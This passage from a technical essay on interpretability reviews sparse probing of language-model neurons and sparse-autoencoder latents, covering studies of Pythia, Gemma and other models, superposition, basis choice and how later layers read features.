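Gurnee and colleagues turned to MLP neurons and a much wider range of features. They studied seven Pythia models, which share a design and training data and range from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons in 6 layers) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons in 32 layers). The probes covered more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, word forms, plain-text features such as capital letters, LaTeX markup, compound words, human languages, programming languages, the source of a document, and facts about people. For each feature, Gurnee and colleagues lowered k from 256 to 1, measured F1 on held-out text, and kept the score of the best layer.

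Their comparison of selection methods, mentioned earlier for k = 8, gives the averages for other small values of k.

| Neurons used (k) | Largest mean difference | Largest L1 weights | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.690 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.755 |

A probe that reads one well-chosen neuron achieves most of the score of a probe that reads eight. Probes on random neurons also do surprisingly well, but those neurons had most likely already passed a filter that kept only 1,024 promising neurons per layer.

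### Reading the curve of accuracy against k

If a probe's score starts high and stays flat as k grows, one neuron is enough to classify the examples. If the score climbs over the first few values of k and then levels off, a small group is enough. A slow climb over hundreds of neurons suggests that each adds a little. The score on held-out text can also fall as k grows, because the extra weights fit noise.

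The heights of the F1 curves are harder to compare than their shapes. If a share p of the examples has the feature, a probe that always predicts "present" gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). That is about 0.20 for the programming languages, where p is 0.11, and 0.67 for a person's gender, where p is 0.5. Using only each model's best layer also gives a 32-layer model more chances of scoring well by luck than a 6-layer one.

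Some collections make the task easier by averaging. The probes for a passage's language, for example, received each neuron's mean activation over roughly 500 tokens. Averaging over tokens reduces noise in the same way as pooling neurons. If a neuron had a d-prime of 0.2 on single tokens and its fluctuations were independent from token to token, averaging 500 of them would raise d-prime to about 4.5. Fluctuations in real text are not fully independent, so the gain is smaller, but a single neuron can still separate the classes far better on averaged passages than on single tokens.

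F1 can also level off too early, because it cannot rise once a probe separates the classes, even if more neurons would widen the gap between them. For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues therefore also plotted the probe's log loss, which fell steadily as k grew and then abruptly stopped improving. They suggest that this kink may mark the number of neurons the model uses for the feature. They expect a model to use more neurons than it needs to separate the classes, because a wide gap protects later layers from interference. If whatever reads the feature has to tolerate noise, the kink is a better guide to the number of neurons it needs than the point where F1 flattens.

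### Compound words and the sum of three neurons

The words "social" and "security" mean something different together than apart, and a model that receives them as separate tokens has to combine them. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such compounds. For each, they used 2,000 short passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending in a different first word followed by its second word.

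Many single neurons almost perfectly separated passages containing a particular compound from near misses. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations occurred on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The probing dataset did not reveal these other responses because its negative examples were only near misses of one compound.

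A few such neurons together can still identify a compound. In Pythia-1B, three neurons in the same layer each responded to "social security", but each responded at least as strongly to some other input. The sum of their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else in the data. Suppose, for example, that each neuron outputs 1 for "social security" and up to 2.5 for its other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2.5 for anything else, so a threshold between 2.5 and 3 identifies the compound.

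This scheme suits short phrases because only one two-word sequence can end at a given token, so two compounds never need the same neurons at once. If each compound uses three neurons and any two compounds share at most one, the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia-1B could encode about 11 million compounds, with each neuron responding to about 4,000 of them. That is the most the code allows, and a real layer probably could not compute so many.

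The sum of three neurons is the clearest example so far of a readout that meets all the limits discussed here. It uses few neurons, gives them equal, positive weights, and leaves some distance between the classes.

### Single neurons for French and Go

Gurnee and colleagues expected features of a whole passage, such as its language, to have their own neurons. Such features matter for almost every token and can occur with almost any other feature, so interference does more harm. The probes found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in code in the programming language Go, or in documents from the US patent office. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in Pythia-1B fires on it only in Go.

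The probes used activations averaged across tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues also recorded these neurons token by token. This ruled out the possibility that the French neuron responded only to French nouns. The neurons still don't match human categories exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. The language samples all came from the European Parliament, so a probe might partly detect a style or topic. Gurnee and colleagues think that each neuron is dedicated to one feature, but say this is extremely difficult to prove because any sample could miss a rare second trigger.

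### Superposition or composition

A low score at k = 1 and a high one at k = 3 can come from superposition, as with "social security", or from a feature made up of simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a living female soccer player. A model could have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, and no representation of the combination.

Suppose that half the people in a dataset are alive, half are women and half play soccer, all independently, so that one in eight has all three properties. If three neurons each respond to one of these properties, a probe on any one neuron finds every living female soccer player, but three out of four people it flags are wrong, which gives an F1 of 0.40. With two neurons F1 is 0.67, and with three it is 1. If the neurons instead responded to three arbitrary collections of phrases, with "social security" the only phrase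 in all three, a probe for that phrase would have exactly the same F1 scores, provided the frequencies were the same.

The neurons differ in what else they respond to. The neuron for women responds to a set a person can describe, while the compound-word neurons respond to a mix of unrelated inputs. A researcher can find this out only by looking at text outside the probing dataset. The distinction may not matter for a later layer that picks out living female soccer players, since it can add up the three neurons either way, but it matters a great deal for any claim that the model has a feature for such players.

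A feature that is a union of narrower features is easier to recognise. The probes found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, and a probe for athletes in general would have to combine them. Only one of these neurons fires for any given athlete, whereas the neurons for a superposed compound fire together. Each athlete neuron also tends to have high precision (few false alarms) and low recall (many misses), while the compound-word neurons all had higher recall than precision. The labels still need checking, because when Gurnee and colleagues looked at which tokens activated the athlete neurons most, they found that the neurons responded to a sport in general, and that the one for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

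### Why a larger model can look less sparse

On average, larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons per feature. The trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people, but the number of neurons changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest plain-text features, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues explain this with two processes. Larger models learn more of the rare features, so a fact that had no neuron in a small model may get one in a large model. Common features such as parts of speech are already present in the smallest model and have less room to change. A large model can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphatic online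 posts.

A sparse probe's score falls when a larger model splits one broad neuron into several more specific ones. Suppose a small model has one neuron for all capitalised words, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations (50 per cent of those words), constants (30 per cent) and shouting (20 per cent). In the larger model, a probe on the best single neuron has perfect precision but finds only half of the words, so its F1 is 0.67. With two neurons F1 rises to 0.89, and with three it reaches 1. Splitting remains a hypothesis for these models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing it by predicting a broad neuron from the sum of a few narrower ones, but leave that to future work.

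### Neurons that the probe passes over

A k-sparse probe gains nothing from a neuron that duplicates one it already includes. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured how common such duplicates are. They trained L1 probes to tell correct answers from made-up ones in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 348,160 neurons. To get clear labels, they sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions the model always or never got right. The probes read each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, not its raw activation.

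On three sets of questions the probes kept 10, 8 and 4 neurons. Nineteen of these 22 neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probes on resampled training data, two runs shared on average between 45 and 69 per cent of the neurons that either had selected. At most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked equally high in a dense probe. These probes can therefore show that a handful of neurons is enough for a given accuracy, but not that the information sits only in those neurons. In the main runs, that accuracy ranged from an AUROC of 0.63 on one set of questions to 0.97 on another.

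### Newer models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran k-sparse probes on eight newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which cover sentiment, facts, code, language and other subjects. Neurons in these models can be strongly active in either the positive or the negative direction, so they treated the two directions as separate units. Their score is the AUROC in the best layer, averaged over tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

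| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |

The overall pattern resembles the one in Pythia. A single neuron does well, adding more neurons helps a little each time, and within each family the larger model scores higher at every k. But the differences are small, and the larger models again have more neurons and usually more layers to choose from. In another set of results in the same paper, the scores at k = 1 are between one and three points lower, which is about as much as the gain from one neuron to four. An average over 113 tasks also can't show whether these models have neurons like the ones for French and Go.

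The results for compound words match those from Pythia more closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B for 1,500 common two-word phrases. In Gemma, the average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89 with one neuron, depending on the layer, and at least 0.98 with eight. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each phrase's best neuron contained the phrase. It did for none of the 1,500 neurons in Gemma and 0.6 per cent of those in Qwen. This is consistent with superposition, although the check is strict, because a neuron can respond reliably to "social security" and still respond more strongly to something else, as the neurons in Pythia did.

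Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, may be an exception. Each token passes through only a few of its many small MLPs, and it has far more neurons per layer in total. Among the neurons in those small MLPs, the strongest example contained the phrase in 20.1 per cent of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence that such models can have more dedicated neurons.

### Falsehood, prefixes and the gap between sparse and dense probes

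The sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues did poorly on two kinds of feature that dense probes detected fairly well. One was whether a word has a particular prefix or suffix. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the token alone determines this, so the information is already in the residual stream's initial vector and no neuron has to compute it. Every neuron reads from the residual stream, so a dense probe could still detect the property by combining weak signals from many neurons. This can't be the full explanation, because a token also determines whether it begins with a capital letter, and small models seemed to represent features of that kind more sparsely than most others.

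Gurnee and colleagues also tested for falsehood, using a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements. Probes with few neurons performed poorly, although the researchers had thought that the models might contain a neuron for falsehood. Accuracy kept rising until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. The filter had kept only 1,024 neurons, so a probe on the full layer might have done better.

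Neurons that are each very weakly related to falsehood are enough to produce such a result. If 1,024 neurons had independent noise and a d-prime of 0.08 each, any one of them would give 51.6 per cent accuracy, and the best weighted sum would give 90 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe detected confusion at an unexpected completion, since most false completions are also surprising. Common misconceptions would help to separate falsehood from surprise, because they are false but not surprising, so a probe for surprise should fail on them.

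A gap between sparse and dense accuracy shows only that the search found no small group of neurons that classifies as well as many neurons do. The feature may be in superposition across a large group, be a union of many narrower features, or lie along a direction that does not line up with individual neurons. The dense probe may be adding up traces of something the model computed elsewhere, or relying on a correlated property such as surprise. Or the filter may have removed part of a good small group, like the noise-cancelling neuron B in the earlier example.

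The size of the gap does not distinguish between these possibilities or measure how hard the property is for the model to use. A transformer's next layer can read more than k neurons, so a property that takes a thousand neurons to decode could be as available to it as one that takes a single neuron. A small gap shows that the property can be decoded from the few selected neurons, but the model may not rely on them.

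## How the choice of units changes the result

The number of units a probe needs depends on the basis, the set of axes in which a researcher writes the activations. Suppose that a layer has two units. The first, a₁, equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The second, a₂, is unrelated to the label and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold on a₁ is always right. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

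b₁ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

b₂ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2

Each new unit mixes the label with the unrelated signal, so a threshold on either unit alone is right only about 84 per cent of the time. The sum of the two units is √2 a₁, so a probe that reads both is always right. The layer still contains the same information, but a probe now needs two units instead of one to read the label without error.

A dense linear probe performs equally well in both bases. If R is the rotation, then

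(Rw)·(Ra) = w·a

so a probe with weights Rw on the rotated units computes the same sum as a probe with weights w on the original ones. The two probes have the same L2 norm, and therefore the same margin and ridge penalty. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that a label that is linear in a set of variables stays linear after any linear map that keeps distinct inputs distinct, although such a map can change the size of the weights.

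Limits on the number or signs of the weights do depend on the basis. A probe needs one positive weight to read a₂ in the original basis, but two weights of opposite sign in the rotated basis, where a₂ = (b₂ − b₁)/√2. The effect is much stronger in a large space, such as the residual stream of Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 units. If one direction in such a space carried the label and all the others carried unrelated signals of the same kind as a₂, a random rotation would leave a typical unit with a weight of about 1/64 on the label. A threshold on that unit would be right 50.6 per cent of the time. A sparsity limit is therefore a claim about which units matter, and it needs a reason for preferring those units to any others.

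### Neurons and the residual stream

An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the values before it gives a different result from rotating them after it. The ReLU, for example, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that output by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the original values first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A network therefore generally can't make up for a rotation of its neurons by adjusting the weights around them. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues expect features to line up with such axes more often than they would by chance, because features that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and can interfere with each other.

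The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices. We can rotate the whole stream by multiplying every matrix that writes to it by a rotation R and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R. Apart from some details of the normalising step, the model then computes exactly what it did before. Training can still favour some axes by accident. In 2023, Nelson Elhage and colleagues found that the residual stream's axes were not arbitrary in practice, and suspected that the cause was the optimiser, which scales its updates separately for each weight. But this accidental preference is a much weaker reason to expect one feature per unit than a basis privileged by design. The 768 units of BERT that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues searched are layer outputs too, so the small number of units they needed may partly depend on an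 arbitrary choice of axes.

### Single neurons against random directions

Rotation could also explain the three "social security" neurons. Even if a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, it could represent the features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Each feature would then be spread across several neurons without any superposition.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the compound-word data in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B. They multiplied the activations by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which turned each layer's 8,192 neurons into 8,192 random combinations of them. In each basis, they took the 100 units with the largest mean difference, trained a 1-sparse probe on each, and compared the F1 scores of the best 50 on held-out text. They repeated this with five random matrices and averaged the results.

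Single neurons predicted the compounds better than random combinations did. Usually one to five neurons scored notably higher than the rest, though the others in the top 50 still did well. Probes with more than one unit also generally had a lower log loss in the neuron basis. Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the neurons' advantage, because the negative examples were only near misses, and other clues in the context could help a random combination.

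This is good evidence that neurons are better units than arbitrary ones, at least for compound words in early layers. But random directions are a weak baseline, and a set of directions chosen to fit the data could give sparser readouts than neurons do.

### Probing on dictionary latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to look for such directions. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers call each feature a latent. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*, an encoder computes the latents u from the activations a, and a decoder rebuilds the activations:

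u = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)

â = W_D u + b_D

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ|uⱼ|, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents. If the latents match the features the model uses, they could supply meaningful units for the residual stream, and limiting the number of latents would also limit the number of concepts.

To train a k-sparse probe on latents, a researcher runs the model on labelled text and passes the activations through the encoder. They then select the k latents whose mean activations differ most between the classes and fit a logistic regression to those latents.

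The encoder does much of the work in such a probe. Each latent has a weight for every unit of the residual stream, so a 1-sparse probe on the latents of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, reads all 3,584 of them. With the encoder above, latent j exceeds a threshold t of zero or more exactly when

wⱼ·a + bⱼ > t

where wⱼ is the latent's row of encoder weights. This is also the rule of a dense linear probe. The difference is that training without labels has already fixed the weights, and the researcher only picks one set from a list. Picking one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so the probe can memorise very little. The limit restricts how freely the researcher can fit the probe, but it doesn't restrict how many units the probe reads.

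Every 1-sparse probe of this kind is also a dense linear probe, so it can't beat the best dense probe when labelled data are unlimited. A probe on several latents sums several ReLUs, so it can draw boundaries that no linear probe can. But the main argument for using latents is that they should help when data are scarce or misleading, or when conditions change.

### Four difficult settings

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tests this case on the 113 datasets that Shabalin and Piotrowski later used for neurons. The harder tasks include predicting whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers probed the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, mostly with 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The baselines, trained directly on the activations, were logistic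 regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes helps a researcher who already has the baselines. For each dataset, they selected the method with the best validation AUROC, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

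| Setting | What the researchers changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Different kinds of test text, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

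SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the four settings, though they sometimes did better on individual datasets. The results for scarce data, imbalance and label noise also held for Llama-3.1-8B with a different type of SAE, but the researchers did not repeat the distribution-shift test on that model.

The scarce-data result is surprising because a dense probe on 3,584 inputs, unlike a 16-latent probe, can memorise 1,024 random labels. But the dense logistic regression had an L2 penalty, tuned on validation data, which makes it somewhat tolerant of input noise. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of limit, and limiting the size of the weights worked at least as well as limiting the number of latents.

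Other researchers have reported better results for SAE probes. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage on a dataset about biological weapons, using each latent's highest value across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this kind of pooling on 60 of their datasets. The share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the baselines a way to combine tokens too, with a probe that computes

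s = Σₜ pₜ (v·aₜ), with pₜ proportional to exp(q·aₜ)

where aₜ is the activation vector at token t, v reads the property, and q learns which tokens to weight most. The SAE probes' share dropped to 8.7 per cent. In 2025, Jack Gallifant and colleagues also reported that SAE probes did better, but compared them with baselines that read only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that pooling alone need not explain the disagreement, since the studies also differ in their representations, features and classifiers.

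### When the test data change

Sparsity should help most under distribution shift. The weak correlations that a dense probe adds up may disappear in new data, while a probe on one meaningful latent should keep working wherever the concept appears.

A sparse autoencoder latent can detect something narrower than its description suggests, and so fail when the data shifts. In one of the eight shifted datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the shifted test set was in French. An automatic description of the best latent read "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", but its AUROC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 on French text. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one.

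Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in AUROC on shifted data. They had a language model rank a probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the less relevant ones. On two of three tasks, using only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. On the third task, identifying politicians, a single latent was not enough. On the "living room" task, the latent that transferred best had a description about laboratory equipment, so a readable description was a poor guide to how a latent would behave on new text.

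In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE and dense probes on a more practical task, detecting requests for harmful help. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples and 3,850 shifted test examples. The training data included several jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. The shifted test set had different requests and jailbreaks, as well as harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as one asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request.

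The dense linear probe was almost perfect on both the original and the shifted data. A probe on one SAE latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but clearly worse on the shifted set. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap.

Inspecting the latents may have improved the dense probe's result. While looking at them, Smith and colleagues noticed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets, and they removed the differences before comparing the probes. A dense probe trained on the uncorrected data might have relied on the formatting and transferred less well. Looking at which latents a sparse probe selects can thus be useful even when the probe is less accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in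 their datasets through latents, but could also find them by checking which tokens a dense probe responded to most.

### Lost information and irregular latents

SAE probes could do worse because they use few latents or because the latents are poor. Smith and colleagues separated these explanations by training a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This probe had no sparsity limit, yet it also did significantly worse on the shifted data. The reconstruction was therefore missing some of the information needed to detect harmful intent, and letting the probe use more latents would not recover it.

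The penalty on active latents can also distort what each latent responds to. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for mammals and another for pigs, so that a sentence about a pig would activate both. Training can reduce the penalty by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent's dictionary entry and turning the mammal latent off for pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. The activations still contain the mammal direction, so a dense probe is unaffected, but a 1-sparse probe on the mammal latent misses every pig. If latents for particular species absorbed 40 per cent of mentions of mammals, the mammal latent would have an F1 of at most 0.75.

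Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption and sparse probing in more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Their sparse-probing score is the accuracy of a probe on the best one, two or five latents. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures. Their training requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. They reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than others did, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee good units. The scores appear repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran the tests on a widely used SAE and came within 0.012 of the published values on all but one measure.

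Latents do not clearly outperform ordinary neurons in sparse probes either. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), probes on one SAE of Gemma-2-2B reached an average AUROC of 0.791 with one latent and 0.859 with five, on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. On the same tasks, the single-neuron probes of Shabalin and Piotrowski scored between 0.837 and 0.883 in the models tabulated earlier. The comparison is rough because the models differ, the neuron probes could use the best layer, and the SAE was trained only briefly. Still, it gives no evidence that sparse readouts need a dictionary, and other work from 2026 finds that circuits can be sparse in neurons too.

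### Known features and random dictionaries

We don't know the true features of a language model, so when an SAE probe detects harmful intent poorly, the SAE may have missed the feature or the model may have no single feature for it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by generating artificial activations from known features. Dense logistic probes identified the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Each property was a single feature by construction, so the SAEs fell short even though a perfect dictionary would have needed only one latent per property.

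*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even larger failure on its own artificial data. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. On real activations, the paper also tested SAEs whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. Sparse probes using five latents from these SAEs scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower than probes on fully trained ones.

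The frozen SAEs were only partly random, since the rest of each network still learned. But the small gap weakens the argument that a good sparse probe has found the model's own features. For almost any property, a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that correlate with it. Success with five latents is therefore evidence about the model's features only to the extent that it exceeds what a random dictionary of the same size achieves.

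Better dictionaries might change these results, although Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that even the model's true features would give sparse probes only a mild advantage. Dense linear probes also have limits under distribution shift. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds that both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar features in superposition. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and two are active at a time with equal strength. If a linear probe is trained to detect feature 1 using only the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the boundary with the largest margin lies midway between those two points. It also passes through the point for the unseen pair (1, 3), so the probe can't classify that pair. A linear probe trained on all three pairs would classify them correctly, so the property is linearly decodable and the failure comes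 from the boundary the first probe learned.

Sparse coding succeeds on such data. For each input, it searches for the few features whose weighted sum reproduces the activations, whereas an SAE encoder computes every latent in a single step. In the example, if strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active, only features 1 and 3 together can produce the unseen point. The search needs no labelled examples of the new pair, but it does need the right dictionary and more computation than a weighted sum.

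## What the next layer of a transformer can read

A neuron in a later MLP layer computes one weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinearity. It can't search for the few features that best explain its input, as sparse coding does. To judge whether a sparse probe resembles such a neuron, we need to express the weighted sum in terms of the earlier layer's neurons.

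### From one neuron to another

Let a be the activations of one MLP layer. Gurnee and colleagues write the layer's effect on the residual stream, leaving attention aside, as

h′ = h + W_out a + b_out

In Pythia-6.9B the output matrix W_out has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. Column j, which I'll write as oⱼ, is the vector that neuron j adds to the stream per unit of activation. A neuron in a later layer, with input weights u and bias b, computes

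p = u·γ(h″) + b

where h″ is the stream as it arrives there. The normalising step γ subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation r, and rescales each entry by a learned amount. If ũ is u with the subtraction and rescaling folded in, the earlier neurons' direct contribution to p is

Σⱼ vⱼaⱼ, with vⱼ = ũ·oⱼ / r

The vⱼ are the later neuron's effective weights on the earlier neurons. Their overall scale changes with r from token to token, but their ratios stay fixed.

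An effective weight is zero only if oⱼ is exactly perpendicular to ũ. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude. Training makes some of these weights much larger than others, but nothing in an ordinary transformer sets them to zero, so a limit on the number of inputs does not describe the later neuron, which reads all 16,384 earlier ones.

An unrestricted dense probe on a layer's neurons can use combinations of them that a later neuron can't. The later neuron has only 4,096 input weights, and these determine all 16,384 of its effective weights on the earlier neurons, so it can't produce most combinations. By Cover's count, a reader that works through the residual stream could fit about 8,000 random labels, while a dense probe on the neurons could fit about 33,000.

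The next layer can't apply a 1-sparse probe either. ũ would have to be perpendicular to the output vectors of the other 16,383 neurons to read neuron j alone, and those vectors generally span the whole space. The later neuron can point its weights along oⱼ, but it then also picks up a little of the other neurons' outputs. If all the output vectors have the same length and 1,600 other neurons are as active as neuron j, their contributions add noise with a standard deviation of √1600/64, or 0.63 of the signal. A 1-sparse probe that works perfectly can therefore overstate how cleanly the next layer receives that neuron's signal.

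### A hundred features at once

What limits the later neuron is interference from everything else in the stream. Suppose that 100 features are active, each adding a vector of length 1 in a random direction. A reader for feature 1 uses that feature's own direction f₁ as its weights and gets

s = 1 + f₁·f₂ + … + f₁·f₁₀₀

Each of the 99 unwanted terms has a variance of 1/4,096, so together they have a standard deviation of √(99/4096), or 0.16. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.4. With the threshold halfway between 0 and 1, the reader makes an error about 0.07 per cent of the time.

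If the reader can use only 100 randomly chosen coordinates of the stream, the signal falls to 100/4,096 of its former size, but the noise falls only to the square root of that fraction. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 1, and the error rate is 31 per cent. Choosing the coordinates where f₁ is largest helps somewhat.

| Coordinates read | Signal-to-noise ratio | Errors, 100 features active | Errors, 400 features active |
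|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 6.4 | 0.07% | 5% |
| 550 largest | 4.7 | 1% | 12% |
| 100 largest | 2.6 | 9% | 26% |
| 100 at random | 1.0 | 31% | 40% |

A researcher using a 100-sparse probe would conclude that the feature is hard to read, even though a single neuron in the next layer could read it almost without error. The example assumes random directions, which is a reasonable starting point for a residual stream with no privileged basis. If training had concentrated the feature on a few coordinates, the sparse probe would do much better.

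### Thresholds and the size of the weights

The last column of the table assumes that the threshold moves to stay halfway, but a neuron's bias is fixed. After normalisation, the interference at a reader with a weight vector of length 1 has a standard deviation of about 1, however many features are active. Each feature contributes 64/√n, where n is the number active, which is 6.4 for 100 features and 3.2 for 400. A neuron whose bias puts its threshold at 3.2 is therefore halfway for 100 features, but with 400 active it misses its feature half the time.

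Rare features also need a threshold above the halfway point. If each of 16,384 later neurons read a different feature, an error rate of 0.07 per cent would produce about 11 false alarms on every token. Moving the threshold from halfway to three quarters of the signal would nearly eliminate them, but the neurons would then miss about 5 per cent of the true cases.

The size of the weights matters when features lie close together. Gurnee and colleagues work through a case in which n features, only one of which can be present at a time, point in equally spaced directions in a plane. Each feature vector has length α, and so do the weights of the neuron that reads it. For a ReLU neuron to output 1 for its own feature and 0 for all the others, it needs

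α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

As the number of features rises from 5 to 100, α rises from 1.2 to 22.5 and b falls from −0.45 to −506. If α couldn't exceed 5, the plane would hold only 22 features. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this combination of large input weights and strongly negative biases in the Pythia models and found it mostly in the first quarter of the layers, where they had also found the superposed compound words. They note that something other than superposition could produce the same pattern.

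A threshold handles this kind of interference well because the features never occur together. Suppose features A and B can co-occur and their directions overlap by 0.3. A reader for A receives 1 from A alone, 0.3 from B alone and 1.3 from both. Subtracting 0.3 removes the false response to B, but the output is 0.7 for A alone and 1 for both, so A with B produces the same output as a stronger A alone. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, both occur together with probability p², which is why Gurnee and colleagues expect superposition to suit rare features.

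### Neurons beyond the smallest sufficient set

A reader that faces interference benefits from a wide gap between the classes, even on text where a narrow gap would be enough. Suppose that several neurons carry the same feature, each with a d-prime of 2 and independent noise. The table gives the error rate for a sum of k of these neurons, first on a clean probing dataset and then with the noise doubled, as it might be on more varied text.

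| Neurons (k) | Errors on the probing dataset | Errors with twice the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 25 | practically none | 0.6% |

F1 on the probing dataset hardly changes after nine neurons, so by that measure the smallest sufficient k is about nine. But going from nine to 25 cuts the errors on harder text by a factor of ten. The smallest sufficient k depends on how easy the researcher's negative examples are, while a later neuron has to work on whatever text the model is given.

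Gurnee and colleagues found such an improvement in a real model when they measured log loss for compound words. In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B, the loss followed a power law in k up to the kink, so each doubling of k cut it by roughly the same proportion. Neurons added well after classification was nearly perfect still widened the gap.

The position of the kink is only weak evidence of how many neurons the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar kink when they replaced the neurons with random combinations of them, and the position of that kink can't be a count of the neurons the model uses. The amount of training data or the way they fitted the probes may partly explain the kink.

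### A probe with the same form as the reader

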